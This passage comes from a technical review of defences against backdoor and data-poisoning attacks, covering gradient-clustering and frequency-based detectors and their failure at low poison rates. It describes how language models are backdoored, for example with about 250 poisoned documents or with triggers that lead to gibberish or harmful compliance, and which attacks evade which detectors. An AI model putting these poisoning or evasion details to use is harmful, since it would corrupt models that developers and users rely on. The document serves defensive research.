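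Only discarding coefficients can change the distance. If the defender keeps just the first coefficient in the example, the distance falls to 0.71. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction is roughly like averaging the table over eight-by-eight blocks. Such averaging makes sense for a photograph, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. In a gradient it mixes unrelated entries, because the internal features have no natural order and a word's number in the vocabulary has little to do with its meaning.

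The averaging probably does little harm. If a gradient is large in only a few scattered rows, its strength is spread across all the frequencies between rows, so any large selection of coefficients keeps some information about those rows. This resembles random projection, a standard way to shorten long lists of numbers while approximately preserving the angles between them, and 2 million coefficients is ample for that. The DCT may therefore work as a compression step.

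A researcher could easily test this explanation by keeping the highest 1/64 of the coefficients, keeping a random 1/64, or shuffling the vocabulary before applying the DCT. Recall should hardly change if the method works by compression. If recall falls sharply, the low frequencies must contain something useful that is not apparent from the algebra.

### The ending that all poisoned answers share

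Poisoned samples could have similar gradients simply because their answers contain the same text. For an answer of T tokens (words or pieces of words), the gradient at the output layer is

G = (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ) hₜᵀ.

Here pₜ is the vector of probabilities the model gives to each vocabulary item at position t, yₜ has a 1 for the correct item and 0 for the others, and hₜ is the vector of internal features at that position. The sum has one term for each token of the answer.

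In all three attacks, every poisoned answer was the correct answer followed by the same invitation to click on a link. Clean answers in these datasets averaged about five tokens and the invitation adds at least seven, so more than half of the terms in a typical poisoned sample's gradient come from this shared text.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose every term has length 1, terms for different tokens are at right angles, and the seven terms for the invitation are the same in every poisoned sample. Two poisoned samples with five other tokens each, none of them shared, then have a cosine similarity of 7/(7 + 5), or 0.58. A poisoned and a clean sample have a similarity of 0 if they have no tokens in common, as do two clean samples. Real gradients don't fit these assumptions exactly, because hₜ also depends on the question. But a model that has not yet been trained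 on the invitation will give its opening words low probability, which makes those terms larger than average.

This calculation connects GraCeFul to learning speed without involving the trigger or any frequency. As in the earlier kernel calculation, if two samples have similar loss gradients, a step on either one reduces the loss on both, so the model fits them quickly. GraCeFul may therefore find samples that the model would learn early, as Wu and colleagues intended, but for a reason unrelated to mapping frequency.

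The effect of layer choice fits this explanation. GraCeFul worked equally well with gradients from the last attention layer, but with gradients from the first one, attacks on FreebaseQA still succeeded 60–99% of the time. Wu and colleagues cite Xu and Zhou's deep frequency principle, but that principle concerns the function that a network's later layers have to learn and doesn't predict how gradient entries vary along their numbering.

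A simpler explanation is that gradients near the output mostly reflect the answer, while gradients in the first layer depend heavily on the wording of the whole prompt, which differs from sample to sample. The trigger words enter the model at the first layer, so if GraCeFul were detecting the trigger itself, that should be a reasonable layer to use.

A control experiment could add the invitation to randomly chosen answers without putting a trigger in the questions. If GraCeFul flags these samples just as reliably, it is detecting repeated text. A defender could find such text with much less computation by counting phrases, since a tenth of the answers end in the same words. Wu and colleagues do not compare their method with a phrase count. They also mention attacks that aim for misleading wrong answers but do not run any. Such attacks would be a harder test if the wrong answers differed.

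### Clustering whole model updates

GraCeFul builds partly on an earlier defence for federated learning, in which several participants, called clients, train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it on its own data and sends back the new parameters, and the server averages them. An attacker who controls a client can train a backdoor into the parameters that client sends back.

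*FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) is designed to find these malicious updates. The server applies a DCT to each client's parameters and keeps a triangle of low-frequency coefficients, about an eighth of the total. It then clusters the clients by cosine distance and averages only the updates in the largest cluster. The method assumes the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients.

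Two findings are cited to justify the method: networks fit low frequencies first, and low DCT frequencies hold most of the strength of a model's weights. Only the first finding is about the frequency of the mapping from inputs to outputs. The DCT describes how weights vary in the order they are numbered, as it does in GraCeFul, so spectral bias gives no clear reason to expect a backdoor to appear in the DCT coefficients.

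In their CIFAR-10 comparison, Fereidooni and colleagues tested a backdoor attack with 25% malicious clients and a label-flipping attack with 49%. Label flipping corrupts training labels to reduce the model's overall accuracy and does not plant a backdoor. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images.

| Defence | Backdoor attack | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.6% | 77.3% |
| No defence | 56.0% | 35.8% |
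| FoolsGold | 77.6% | 48.9% |
| DeepSight | 83.9% | 63.7% |
| FLAME | 85.6% | 65.4% |
| FreqFed | 86.5% | 77.1% |

All four defences in the table reduced backdoor success to 0% on CIFAR-10 and the two other datasets compared. Fereidooni and colleagues describe FreqFed as the only defence effective on all three, but its advantage against backdoors was slightly better clean accuracy. They list FLAME among the defences that work directly on weights, so finding these backdoors evidently does not require the DCT. FreqFed did much better than the others against label flipping. It is unclear whether the DCT was responsible, because the methods differ in other ways and Fereidooni and colleagues did not test FreqFed without the DCT.

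One of their experiments seems to support the frequency explanation. They simulated an attacker who tries to hide the backdoor in the high frequencies by replacing the model's low-frequency coefficients with those of a clean model after every epoch. The backdoor did not take hold, even without a defence. But this procedure repeatedly undoes much of the training, and on MNIST it also reduced ordinary accuracy from 96.8% to 83.9%. Replacing an equally important set of coefficients at other frequencies would have been a useful control.

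### When every participant holds some poison

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a different threat, in which all the clients are honest organisations fine-tuning a language model together. Each has unknowingly collected poisoned samples from its users or from public datasets.

FreqFed cannot handle this case because there is no clean group of updates to select. If a tenth of each client's data is poisoned in the same way, every update moves the model mostly towards the ordinary task and slightly towards the backdoor. The updates look alike, and averaging them preserves the backdoor they share. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 25 clients on all 16 combinations of four datasets and four triggers. With FreqFed, attack success remained above 90% in 13 of them.

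Methods that examine individual samples also do worse when each client works alone. CUBE, which had found every poisoned sample in Wu and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, found none in any of the 16 tests. Zhao and colleagues think the clients had too little data for CUBE's initial epoch of training.

GraCeFul did poorly when WebQA was divided among ten clients. On Llama, its recall fell to 49% for the word trigger and 47% for the sentence trigger, and the attacks succeeded about 90% of the time. The F1 scores of 21–22% imply that it also discarded about a third of the clean samples, so it did little better than chance. Recall on Vicuna was higher, at 66% and 79%.

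Small local datasets do not fully explain the failure. With 25 clients, each had even fewer WebQA samples, yet GraCeFul's recall was between 68% and 83%. Recall was 100% on FreebaseQA, where each of the 25 clients had 200 samples. When there are few samples, forcing them into two groups may separate them by some difference between the questions other than poisoning, and how often this happens probably depends on the dataset.

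### Sharing cluster centres

ProtegoFed lets the clients help each other without exchanging samples. It runs once, before training:

1. Each client computes a gradient for each of its samples, using a small trainable matrix in the last attention layer. For Llama-2-7B this gives 16,384 numbers per sample.
2. It applies a DCT, places the samples on a plane with UMAP, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together, and clusters them.
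3. It averages the gradients, after the DCT, in its largest cluster and sends this average, the cluster's centre, to the server.
4. The server clusters the centres from all the clients, averages those in the largest cluster, and sends the result back.
5. Each client adds this global centre to its own data as an extra sample and clusters again. It keeps the samples that end up in the same cluster as the global centre and discards the rest.

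In step 2, each client runs two clustering algorithms and compares them by silhouette score, which measures how much closer samples are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. If the better score is below 0.4 and the other is below 0.2, the client treats all its data as clean. This avoids GraCeFul's problem of always discarding a group. When Zhao and colleagues ran ProtegoFed on unpoisoned data, clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

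The global centre matters most for clients whose own data are mostly poisoned. The largest cluster in such a client's data contains the poisoned samples, so a client working alone would discard its clean samples instead. In one test, 40% of the clients had 10% poisoned data. The rest were split into two equal groups with 70% poisoned data, and each group had a different trigger and output. Recall was 11% without the global centre and 99% with it. The method worked even though 46% of all the data was poisoned, probably because the two attacks produced separate clusters of centres, each smaller than the clean one. If both groups had used the same output, their centres might have formed the largest cluster.

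ProtegoFed also provides the best available evidence on whether the DCT is necessary. Zhao and colleagues varied the layer, the clustering method and the number of dimensions, but like Wu and colleagues, they report no test on raw gradients. However, they describe a DCT with the standard scaling and mention no discarded coefficients. A DCT that keeps every coefficient under this scaling preserves all distances and angles between samples. UMAP and the clustering depend on those distances, so raw gradients should give the same clusters, apart from random variation in UMAP. If the description is complete, ProtegoFed in effect clusters raw gradients, and its high recall shows that they are sufficient.

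The results for different parts of the model are less informative about frequency than they seem. In the earlier notation for low-rank adaptation, the correction to a layer is RLx, and ProtegoFed uses the gradient of R. Its recall on WebQA was 100% with the gradient of R from the last layer, 82% from the middle layer and 28% from the first. With the gradient of L from the last layer, recall was only 37%.

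Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor result for L to its random starting values. Judging from the formula, a more basic reason may be that R starts at zero. At first, a small change to L therefore has no effect on the output, and the gradient of L is exactly zero for every sample. Unless some training had already taken place, the clients would have had nothing to cluster in L's gradients.

### How well ProtegoFed works

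With 25 clients and 10% of each client's data poisoned, ProtegoFed found 100% of the poisoned samples in 14 of the 16 tests. In the other two, which both used the pair of trigger words, it found 99.4% on NQ and 92% on WebQA. (The 92% is from the paper's table, but its text gives 99.1%.) Attack success was 0% in all 16 tests. When the share of poisoned samples varied between clients from 0 to 40%, ProtegoFed still found at least 98% of them, compared with 34–97% for GraCeFul.

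One of the four triggers was a rewriting of the text in biblical style, which had been the hardest for MuScleLoRA to block on film reviews. ProtegoFed found all of these samples on every dataset. It may be detecting the output rather than the trigger, since biblical style changes different words in every question, but Zhao and colleagues used the same output, an invitation to click on a link, in all four attacks.

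They also tested nine models on FreebaseQA, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-2-70B. Recall ranged from 95% to 100% and attack success was always 0%, but precision varied more. F1 was at least 99.9% for seven models, but only 68% for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Gemma-2-9B, so about 47% and 38%, respectively, of the samples discarded for those two models were clean. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier.

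Clustering took about 13 seconds in total on WebQA, or around 1% of the training time. The privacy risk is harder to judge. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct training samples from gradients. Zhao and colleagues point out that a cluster's centre does not correspond to any single sample, but they do not measure how much someone could still infer from it, especially when a client has few samples.

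ProtegoFed fails when most clients hold mainly poisoned data from the same attack. It also relies on clients to discard the samples it flags, which a malicious client would not do. When 40% of the clients were malicious, attack success was 40% with ProtegoFed alone and 0% with FreqFed added. FreqFed rejects updates from malicious clients, and ProtegoFed cleans the data of honest ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attack meant to evade ProtegoFed, in which one trigger led to any of four different outputs. They argue that this gives the backdoor mapping a higher frequency, closer to that of the clean mapping. ProtegoFed's recall fell to 62%, and its F1 score of 38% implies that only about 27% of the flagged samples were poisoned. But the attack succeeded just 0.75% of the time without a defence. Zhao and colleagues conclude that raising the frequency enough to hide the backdoor prevents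 the model from learning it.

Recall may also have dropped because the poisoned answers no longer shared a single ending. Their gradients would then be less alike, and the model would have only a quarter as many samples from which to learn each output. A researcher could separate the two explanations by using four triggers, each always paired with its own output. Each trigger's rule would then be low-frequency by Zhao and colleagues' reasoning, but the poisoned samples would still have four different endings. If recall fell in that test too, the loss of the shared ending would be the more likely explanation. It is also unclear how Zhao and colleagues scored an attack with four acceptable outputs.

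## Finding poisoned images by their frequency content

Some detectors look for traces of the trigger in the image itself rather than in how the network learns. They use the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to split each image into frequency components, then check for high-frequency components that ordinary photographs lack. This measures image frequency, whereas spectral bias concerns mapping frequency (how rapidly a network's output changes with its input), so these detectors neither rely on spectral bias nor test it. Applying the DCT to images is easier to justify than applying it to gradients, because pixels have a natural order.

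### One bright pixel in a smooth row

Take a row of eight pixels whose brightness rises in steps of 4 from 100 to 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. In a second version of the row, the fifth pixel is 100 levels brighter, at 216 instead of 116. The DCT formula given earlier produces these weights:

| Wave | Smooth row | Row with one bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 912 | 1,012 |
| 1 (slowest) | −51.5 | −71.0 |
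| 2 | 0 | −92.4 |
| 3 | −5.4 | 50.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 70.7 |
| 5 | −1.6 | −84.8 |
| 6 | 0 | −38.3 |
| 7 (fastest) | −0.4 | 97.7 |

The smooth row consists almost entirely of the constant and the slowest wave. The DCT of a sum is the sum of the DCTs, so the bright pixel adds the weights of a lone spike. A spike contains slow and fast waves in broadly similar amounts. The constant term grows by only 11%, but the weight of the fastest wave rises from almost zero to 97.7. The contrast is smaller in a real photograph, which already has some sharp edges.

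### Why triggers leave high-frequency traces

Zeng and colleagues averaged the two-dimensional DCT over 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from PubFig, a dataset of face photographs. They did the same for copies that each carried one of eight triggers from earlier attacks, though not every trigger suited both datasets. All eight triggers added strong high-frequency components.

A small patch with hard edges has the same effect as the bright pixel. Some larger triggers are fine-grained noise, and others are pictures laid over the whole photograph. Zeng and colleagues argue that combining two unrelated images makes neighbouring pixels differ more.

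That argument seems incomplete. The DCT of a blend is the weighted sum of two DCTs, so blending two ordinary photographs should give a spectrum with roughly the usual shape. The blended trigger they tested was a Hello Kitty cartoon, and its hard outlines probably explain much of the trace.

The last kind of trigger is a facial feature, such as a smile, produced by a generative adversarial network (GAN). GANs build an image by repeatedly enlarging a small array of numbers, a step called upsampling. Earlier research on detecting fake images had found that upsampling leaves high-frequency traces.

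### Training a detector without knowing the trigger

A defender who does not know the trigger has no poisoned images to train a detector on. Zeng and colleagues get around this by making imitations. They take clean images and alter a copy of each in one of five ways:

- a white rectangle of random size in a random place
- a rectangle of random size, brightness and position
- random noise
- shadows of random shape
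- a faint overlay of another image from the dataset

The detector is a classifier trained on the discrete cosine transforms (DCTs) of clean and altered images to tell the two apart. For CIFAR-10, the training set had 100,000 images, half of them altered. The classifier needs no access to the model under attack, so a defender can use it to screen either training data or the inputs to a finished model. The defender does need clean images similar to the ones being screened.

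The table gives the share of triggered images that the classifier caught. None of these triggers appeared in its training data.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 90.5% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Trojan watermark | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trojan square | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Natural image | 99.6% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Blended cartoon | 96.3% | 99.4% | 100% |
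| Faint change to the whole image | 100% | 100% | – |
| Change to a few pixels | 100% | 99.9% | – |
| GAN-generated facial feature | – | – | 100% |
| *Clean images wrongly flagged* | 2.3% | 12.1% | 1.4% |

The average detection rate is 98.5%. The last row follows from the accuracies Zeng and colleagues report, because half of the test images were clean. Their accuracy for the GAN trigger implies a false positive rate of 12% instead of 1.4%, which may be a copying error. A rate of 12% is high for a filter on training data, where most images are usually clean.

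The DCT made a large difference. When Zeng and colleagues trained classifiers on raw pixels instead, the detection rate for the white square on CIFAR-10 was 1.4%. On PubFig, the pixel classifier caught 72% of the images with the square but also flagged about 66% of the clean ones. The DCT can be reversed, so it adds no information. It probably helps because a patch changes different pixels depending on where it is placed, while its high-frequency content always appears in the same part of the DCT table.

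Poisoned images were harder to detect when they were small. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier detected only 28% of the images with the white square, and Zeng and colleagues needed six convolutional layers to exceed 90% on every trigger. A linear classifier was enough for images wider than about 160 pixels, which they attribute to larger images having more high-frequency coefficients.

The classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, did not transfer well to the traffic signs in GTSRB. It caught at least 96% of the signs with triggers, but it also flagged 63% of the clean ones. When Zeng and colleagues tuned it on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies, false positives fell to about 17% in most tests, but detection of the blended cartoon fell from 96% to 46%. The amount of high-frequency content that counts as unusual evidently depends on the dataset.

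The classifier caught only 55% of the GTSRB images that carried a smooth trigger, which Zeng and colleagues had designed to avoid high-frequency traces.

### Retests by other researchers

Two papers from 2023 used this detector as a baseline. They measured AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen triggered image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

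*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) reports results on five datasets, with two network architectures for each. The table gives the detector's AUROC on three of these datasets with one architecture. The other architecture gave similar results.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
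| Blended | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Input-aware (visible, different for each image) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SSBA (invisible, different for each image) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

Detection of BadNets gets worse as the images get larger, the opposite of what Zeng and colleagues found with faces. This may be because a small patch contributes little to the DCT of a large image, and photographs of animals or foliage contain many sharp edges of their own. Portraits tend to have smoother backgrounds.

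In the same tests, detection of smooth triggers looks better when measured by AUROC, which is between 0.83 and 0.96. AUROC does not depend on a fixed threshold, so images with these triggers tend to score higher than clean ones even if most of them fall below the detector's usual threshold. To use this difference in scores, a defender would have to find a better threshold without knowing the trigger.

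*SCALE-UP* (2023) reports that the detector reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.89 on three patch attacks, but only 0.46 on WaNet with CIFAR-10 and 0.43 with Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it also scored 0.50 against the attack that the other paper calls SSBA, compared with 0.90 in that paper. The two groups may have implemented the attack or the detector differently.

They agree about WaNet. Warping moves pixels slightly without adding an edge, so the image still has the spectrum of a photograph. A value below 0.5 means the detector scores warped images as slightly more ordinary than clean ones. This could happen because warping software computes each new pixel as an average of its neighbours, which blurs the image a little.

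Both papers propose methods that query the model under attack, and these did much better on WaNet. They can test whether the model reacts to something in the image, which a detector given only the image cannot do. One method corrupts an image with noise, blur and similar effects, and records how severe each must be before the model's prediction changes. Its AUROC on WaNet was between 0.89 and 0.99. The other multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Its AUROC was at least 0.92.

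### FREAK and the frequencies a model relies on

FREAK combines image frequency with the model's response. Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Don't FREAK Out*, reasoned that a model with a backdoor should rely on different image frequencies when the trigger is present. Their method first measures which frequencies matter for one image:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the image, which gives the strength, or magnitude, of each wave in it.
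2. Compute the gradient of the model's highest class score with respect to each magnitude. This estimates how much the score would change if that wave became slightly stronger.
3. Mark the 5,000 waves with the largest gradients on a grid, and add up the marks in blocks to get a coarse map.

The defender does this for 32 clean images and averages the results to get a reference map. She then computes the Wasserstein distance between the reference and the map of each of another 128 clean images. This distance measures how much of one map has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. She fits a bell curve to the distances and computes the log-likelihood of each, a score that falls as the distance becomes less typical. If a new image's score differs from the average clean score by more than α standard deviations, she treats the image as poisoned. Hammoud and colleagues set α to 1.

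For example, suppose each image has a single distance, and the clean distances follow a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The formula then flags distances below about 6.9 or above about 13.1, which would include about 12% of clean images.

Hammoud and colleagues tested FREAK on ImageNet with 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images for each attack. They give the poison rate as 5% in one place and 10% in another. The first three attacks in the table place their triggers directly in the image's frequencies.

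| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CYO | 99.3% | 1.6% |
| FTrojan | 100% | 1.4% |
| FIBA | 90.2% | 5.3% |
| BadNets | 96.6% | 2.7% |
| SIG | 84.5% | 4.7% |
| Blend | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| WaNet | 2.3% | 2.0% |

The false positive rates are well below 12%, perhaps because a few very unusual clean images widened the limits. FREAK was weaker against FIBA, which alters low image frequencies. Hammoud and colleagues point out that a clean model also relies on these frequencies. Using twice or eight times as many images for the reference map hardly changed the results.

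FREAK flagged WaNet images about as often as clean ones. It also missed most of the blended images, which the detector by Zeng and colleagues usually caught. The two methods can disagree because an image may contain unusual frequencies without the model relying on them in an unusual way.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Checkerboard* that FREAK's scores for clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images overlapped substantially, so FREAK caught 49% of the triggered images and flagged 14% of the clean ones.

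A detector can find a trigger hidden in image frequencies without analyzing those frequencies. *SCR* (2026) compares nine detectors on CIFAR-10. When FTrojan poisoned 5% of the data, eight of them found at least 95% of the poisoned images. One of the eight, Beatrix, examines correlations among the network's internal features, and it found all the poisoned images while flagging 3.7% of the clean ones. The comparison does not include FREAK or the detector by Zeng and colleagues.

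### How convolutional networks respond to a trigger's image frequency

The detectors use image frequency to find triggers, but this doesn't establish whether frequency affects how easily a network learns them. Rao, Wang and Liu studied this question in *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* (2024) by training convolutional networks on only part of each image's spectrum. One version of the data kept only waves whose horizontal and vertical frequencies were both in the lowest third. Another kept only waves whose frequencies were both above that limit. Both versions left out waves with a high frequency in one direction and a low frequency in the other.

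With only high frequencies, the networks could memorise the clean training images but classified new ones poorly. But they learned the poisoned images quickly and responded to the trigger in new images. With only low frequencies, the networks learned the ordinary task and the visible triggers but had difficulty with the invisible ones, WaNet and ISSBA. Rao and colleagues explain that invisible triggers change the low frequencies too little for a network to learn from them.

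They also connect their results to the frequency principle. They argue that the label of an ordinary photograph depends mainly on coarse shapes, so a network fits low image frequencies first and high ones later. They cite theorems by Luo and colleagues in support, but those theorems are about mapping frequency and do not establish the claim about image frequencies.

Rao and colleagues also tested fixed random noise as the trigger, varying its strength. A strength of 0.06 was enough for a high attack success rate when the noise was in the high frequencies. Low-frequency noise needed a strength of 0.8, and the attack still succeeded less often.

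The triggers' lengths differ by less than these figures do, because the high-frequency band contains more waves. If Rao and colleagues used the same bands as in their first experiment, each colour channel of a 32 by 32 image has 441 waves in the high band and 121 in the low band. The lengths are then proportional to 0.06 × √441 = 1.26 for the high-frequency trigger and 0.8 × √121 = 8.8 for the low-frequency one, which makes the low-frequency trigger about seven times as long.

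The networks learned the shorter trigger better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that triggers are easy to learn because the rule is low in frequency. By the earlier argument from trigger length, a trigger one-seventh as long needs a mapping frequency seven times as high, so it should have been harder to learn.

A better explanation is that clean photographs differ mainly in their low frequencies, so a faint low-frequency trigger is lost among ordinary differences. They vary much less in their high frequencies, where even a faint trigger stands out. This agrees with Flynn and colleagues' prediction that a trigger has the most effect in the directions where clean data vary least. The small filters in convolutional networks may also contribute, since they compare neighbouring pixels and so respond readily to fine patterns.

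### How the two frequencies are related

Image frequency and mapping frequency are two properties of the same vector k. This vector represents a frequency in the network's mapping and has one number for each pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. Its length is the mapping frequency, and its image frequency depends on how finely the pattern in the picture alternates.

An image of two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, is enough to show this. The output is cos(2π(k₁x₁ + k₂x₂)).

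| k | Mapping frequency | Image frequency of the pattern | How the output behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | Low | Changes slowly as both pixels brighten |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.14 | High | Changes slowly as one brightens and the other darkens |
| (5, 5) | 7.1 | Low | Changes quickly as both pixels brighten |
| (5, −5) | 7.1 | High | Changes quickly as one brightens and the other darkens |

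A pattern with a high image frequency can have a low-frequency mapping, as with the checkerboard trigger described earlier. The traces that Zeng and colleagues found therefore neither support nor contradict the claim by Wu and colleagues that backdoor mappings are low-frequency. Zeng and colleagues' detector would give a triggered image the same score whether or not a network had been trained on it.

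FREAK comes closer to connecting the two quantities because it measures how strongly the output responds to each image frequency. But it measures only the slope of the response at a single image, and a steep slope is not evidence of a high mapping frequency. FREAK also examines the model only after training, so it cannot show when the model learned the trigger.

The two frequencies are independent in principle, but the data can link them. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that networks fitted waves in the labels most readily along low image frequencies, whereas Rao and colleagues found that high image frequencies were better for triggers. These results are compatible because the photographs differ from one another most at low image frequencies. The network had to learn from those differences to fit the label waves, but they act as noise when a network is learning a trigger.

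A direct test would use triggers of equal length but different image frequency, keep the poison rate and labels the same, and record when the loss on the poisoned samples falls. If mapping frequency alone determined how fast the network learns, the losses should fall at about the same time. The results of Rao and colleagues suggest that the network would fit the triggers with high image frequency sooner.

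Image-frequency detectors could still be useful alongside methods based on early learning. Loss-based methods may miss faint triggers, but some of these triggers leave clear high-frequency traces. The WaNet attack leaves almost no such traces, and Gao and colleagues found that Anti-Backdoor Learning, a loss-based method, also separated its poisoned samples poorly.

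## How well detection works when poisoned samples are rare

Wu et al., Zhao et al. and Li et al. ran most of their detection tests at a poison rate of 10%. An attacker who plants a few hundred documents in a corpus of millions poisons a much smaller share. Because precision falls as poisoned samples get rarer, a detector that does well in these tests may be much less useful on such a corpus.

### Precision at low poison rates

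If a share π of the samples is poisoned, a detector with recall r and false positive rate f has

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The table applies this to a million documents and a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| | 10% poisoned | 250 documents poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 100,000 | 250 |
| Clean documents | 900,000 | 999,750 |
| Poisoned documents flagged (99%) | 99,000 | 247.5 |
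| Clean documents flagged (1%) | 9,000 | 9,997.5 |
| All documents flagged | 108,000 | 10,245 |
| Precision | 91.7% | 2.4% |

For half of the flags to be correct in the second case, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.025%, or one clean document in 4,000.

Real detectors are further from this than the one in the example. *RPP* (2026) proposes a detector and lists the recall and false positive rates of many others on ten image attacks. The next table applies the formula to the rates of some of those detectors, including Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and the spectral signatures method.

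| Detector and attack | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 10% | Precision at 1% | Precision at 250 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 99% | 1% | 92% | 50% | 2.4% |
| Spectral signatures, BadNets | 93.1% | 5.6% | 65% | 14% | 0.4% |
| ABL, BadNets | 86.4% | 3.9% | 71% | 18% | 0.6% |
| ABL, WaNet | 78.6% | 8.2% | 52% | 9% | 0.2% |
| ABL, Narcissus | 1.8% | 2.8% | 7% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

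On Narcissus, a clean-label attack, ABL flagged clean samples more often than poisoned ones, so picking samples at random would have worked better.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the defender does with the flagged documents. Reading all 10,245 in the example at one minute each would take about 170 hours. Deleting them unread removes only 1% of the clean data, which hardly matters if the deleted clean documents are a random sample. Often they aren't, because a loss-based method tends to flag near-copies and easy samples. False alarms matter more for a defence that trains the model against the flagged samples, as ABL does, because the model would mostly be unlearning correct data.

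The defender also can't tell from the number of flags whether anyone has attacked. In a clean corpus of a million documents, the same detector would flag 10,000, only 245 fewer than in the poisoned one. A rise in its false positive rate from 1% to 1.025% would add about as many flags, and real rates vary by much more. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that a clustering detector could raise about 3% false alarms on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, depending only on the random seed used in training. The same detector raised none on a dataset of chest X-rays.

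### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

The figure of 250 documents comes from the largest published experiments on poisoning the initial training of language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times, which made 72 models in total.

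Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and 400 to 900 random tokens. The goal was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training.

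The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but backdooring it took no more poisoned documents. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If clean documents were as long on average as the poisoned ones, the largest corpus had about 155 million documents, so fewer than two in a million were poisoned. In that corpus, the example detector would flag about 1.5 million clean documents, and only about one in 6,250 flagged documents would be poisoned.

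Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, which is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and fitted a formula to the results. According to the formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000. They caution that other formulas could fit about as well.

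Given these results, tests of detectors at a 10% poison rate use a realistic number of poisoned samples but far too little clean data. The FreebaseQA dataset that Wu and colleagues used has 5,000 training samples, so 10% is 500 samples, as many as in the largest attack on the 13-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues found that models began to show backdoor behaviour at a poison rate of about 2%, which is roughly 65 to 100 samples in their datasets.

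Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors and did not establish whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a small simulation of such training, about 100 corrective examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo to below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated the backdoor in the open model Pythia-6.9B. Further training on clean text weakened the Pythia backdoor slowly.

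### What happens to clusters and fixed shares

If an attack needs a certain number of poisoned documents to work, the filter's recall determines how many the attacker has to plant. A filter with 99% recall misses two or three of 250 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed. But an attacker who plants 25,000 would still get about 250 through. The attacker therefore has to plant 100 times as many documents at 99% recall and ten times as many at 90%, provided that the documents the filter misses are as effective as the others at implanting the backdoor. This could justify deleting 1% of a corpus even when nearly all of the deleted documents are clean.

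As poisoned samples get rarer, recall will probably fall for methods that compare the samples in a dataset with each other. It should stay about the same for a detector that scores each sample independently, such as Zeng and colleagues' classifier for image frequencies.

GraCeFul always discards the smaller of two clusters. If 500 of 5,000 similar questions have answers with the same ending, the clustering may well separate those 500 from the rest. In a million web documents with 250 poisoned ones, it is more likely to separate the documents by language, or prose from program code. The method could then discard a lot of useful text and keep the poisoned documents. GraCeFul blocked the attack at every poison rate Wu and colleagues tested on WebQA, but that dataset has only about 3,400 training questions, all of one kind.

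Splitting a corpus of a million documents into 200 batches of 5,000 doesn't solve this, because each batch would have only one or two of the 250 poisoned documents, too few to form a cluster. Clustering the whole corpus at once takes a lot of storage and computation. GraCeFul keeps about 8 megabytes of gradient coefficients per sample, or about 8 terabytes for the whole corpus, and there would be 500 billion pairs of documents to compare.

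Spectral signatures have a similar problem. Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires clean and poisoned samples to be about 24.5 standard deviations apart when 1% of samples are poisoned, and about 155 apart when 250 per million are. The method could still work at smaller distances, but the guarantee would not apply.

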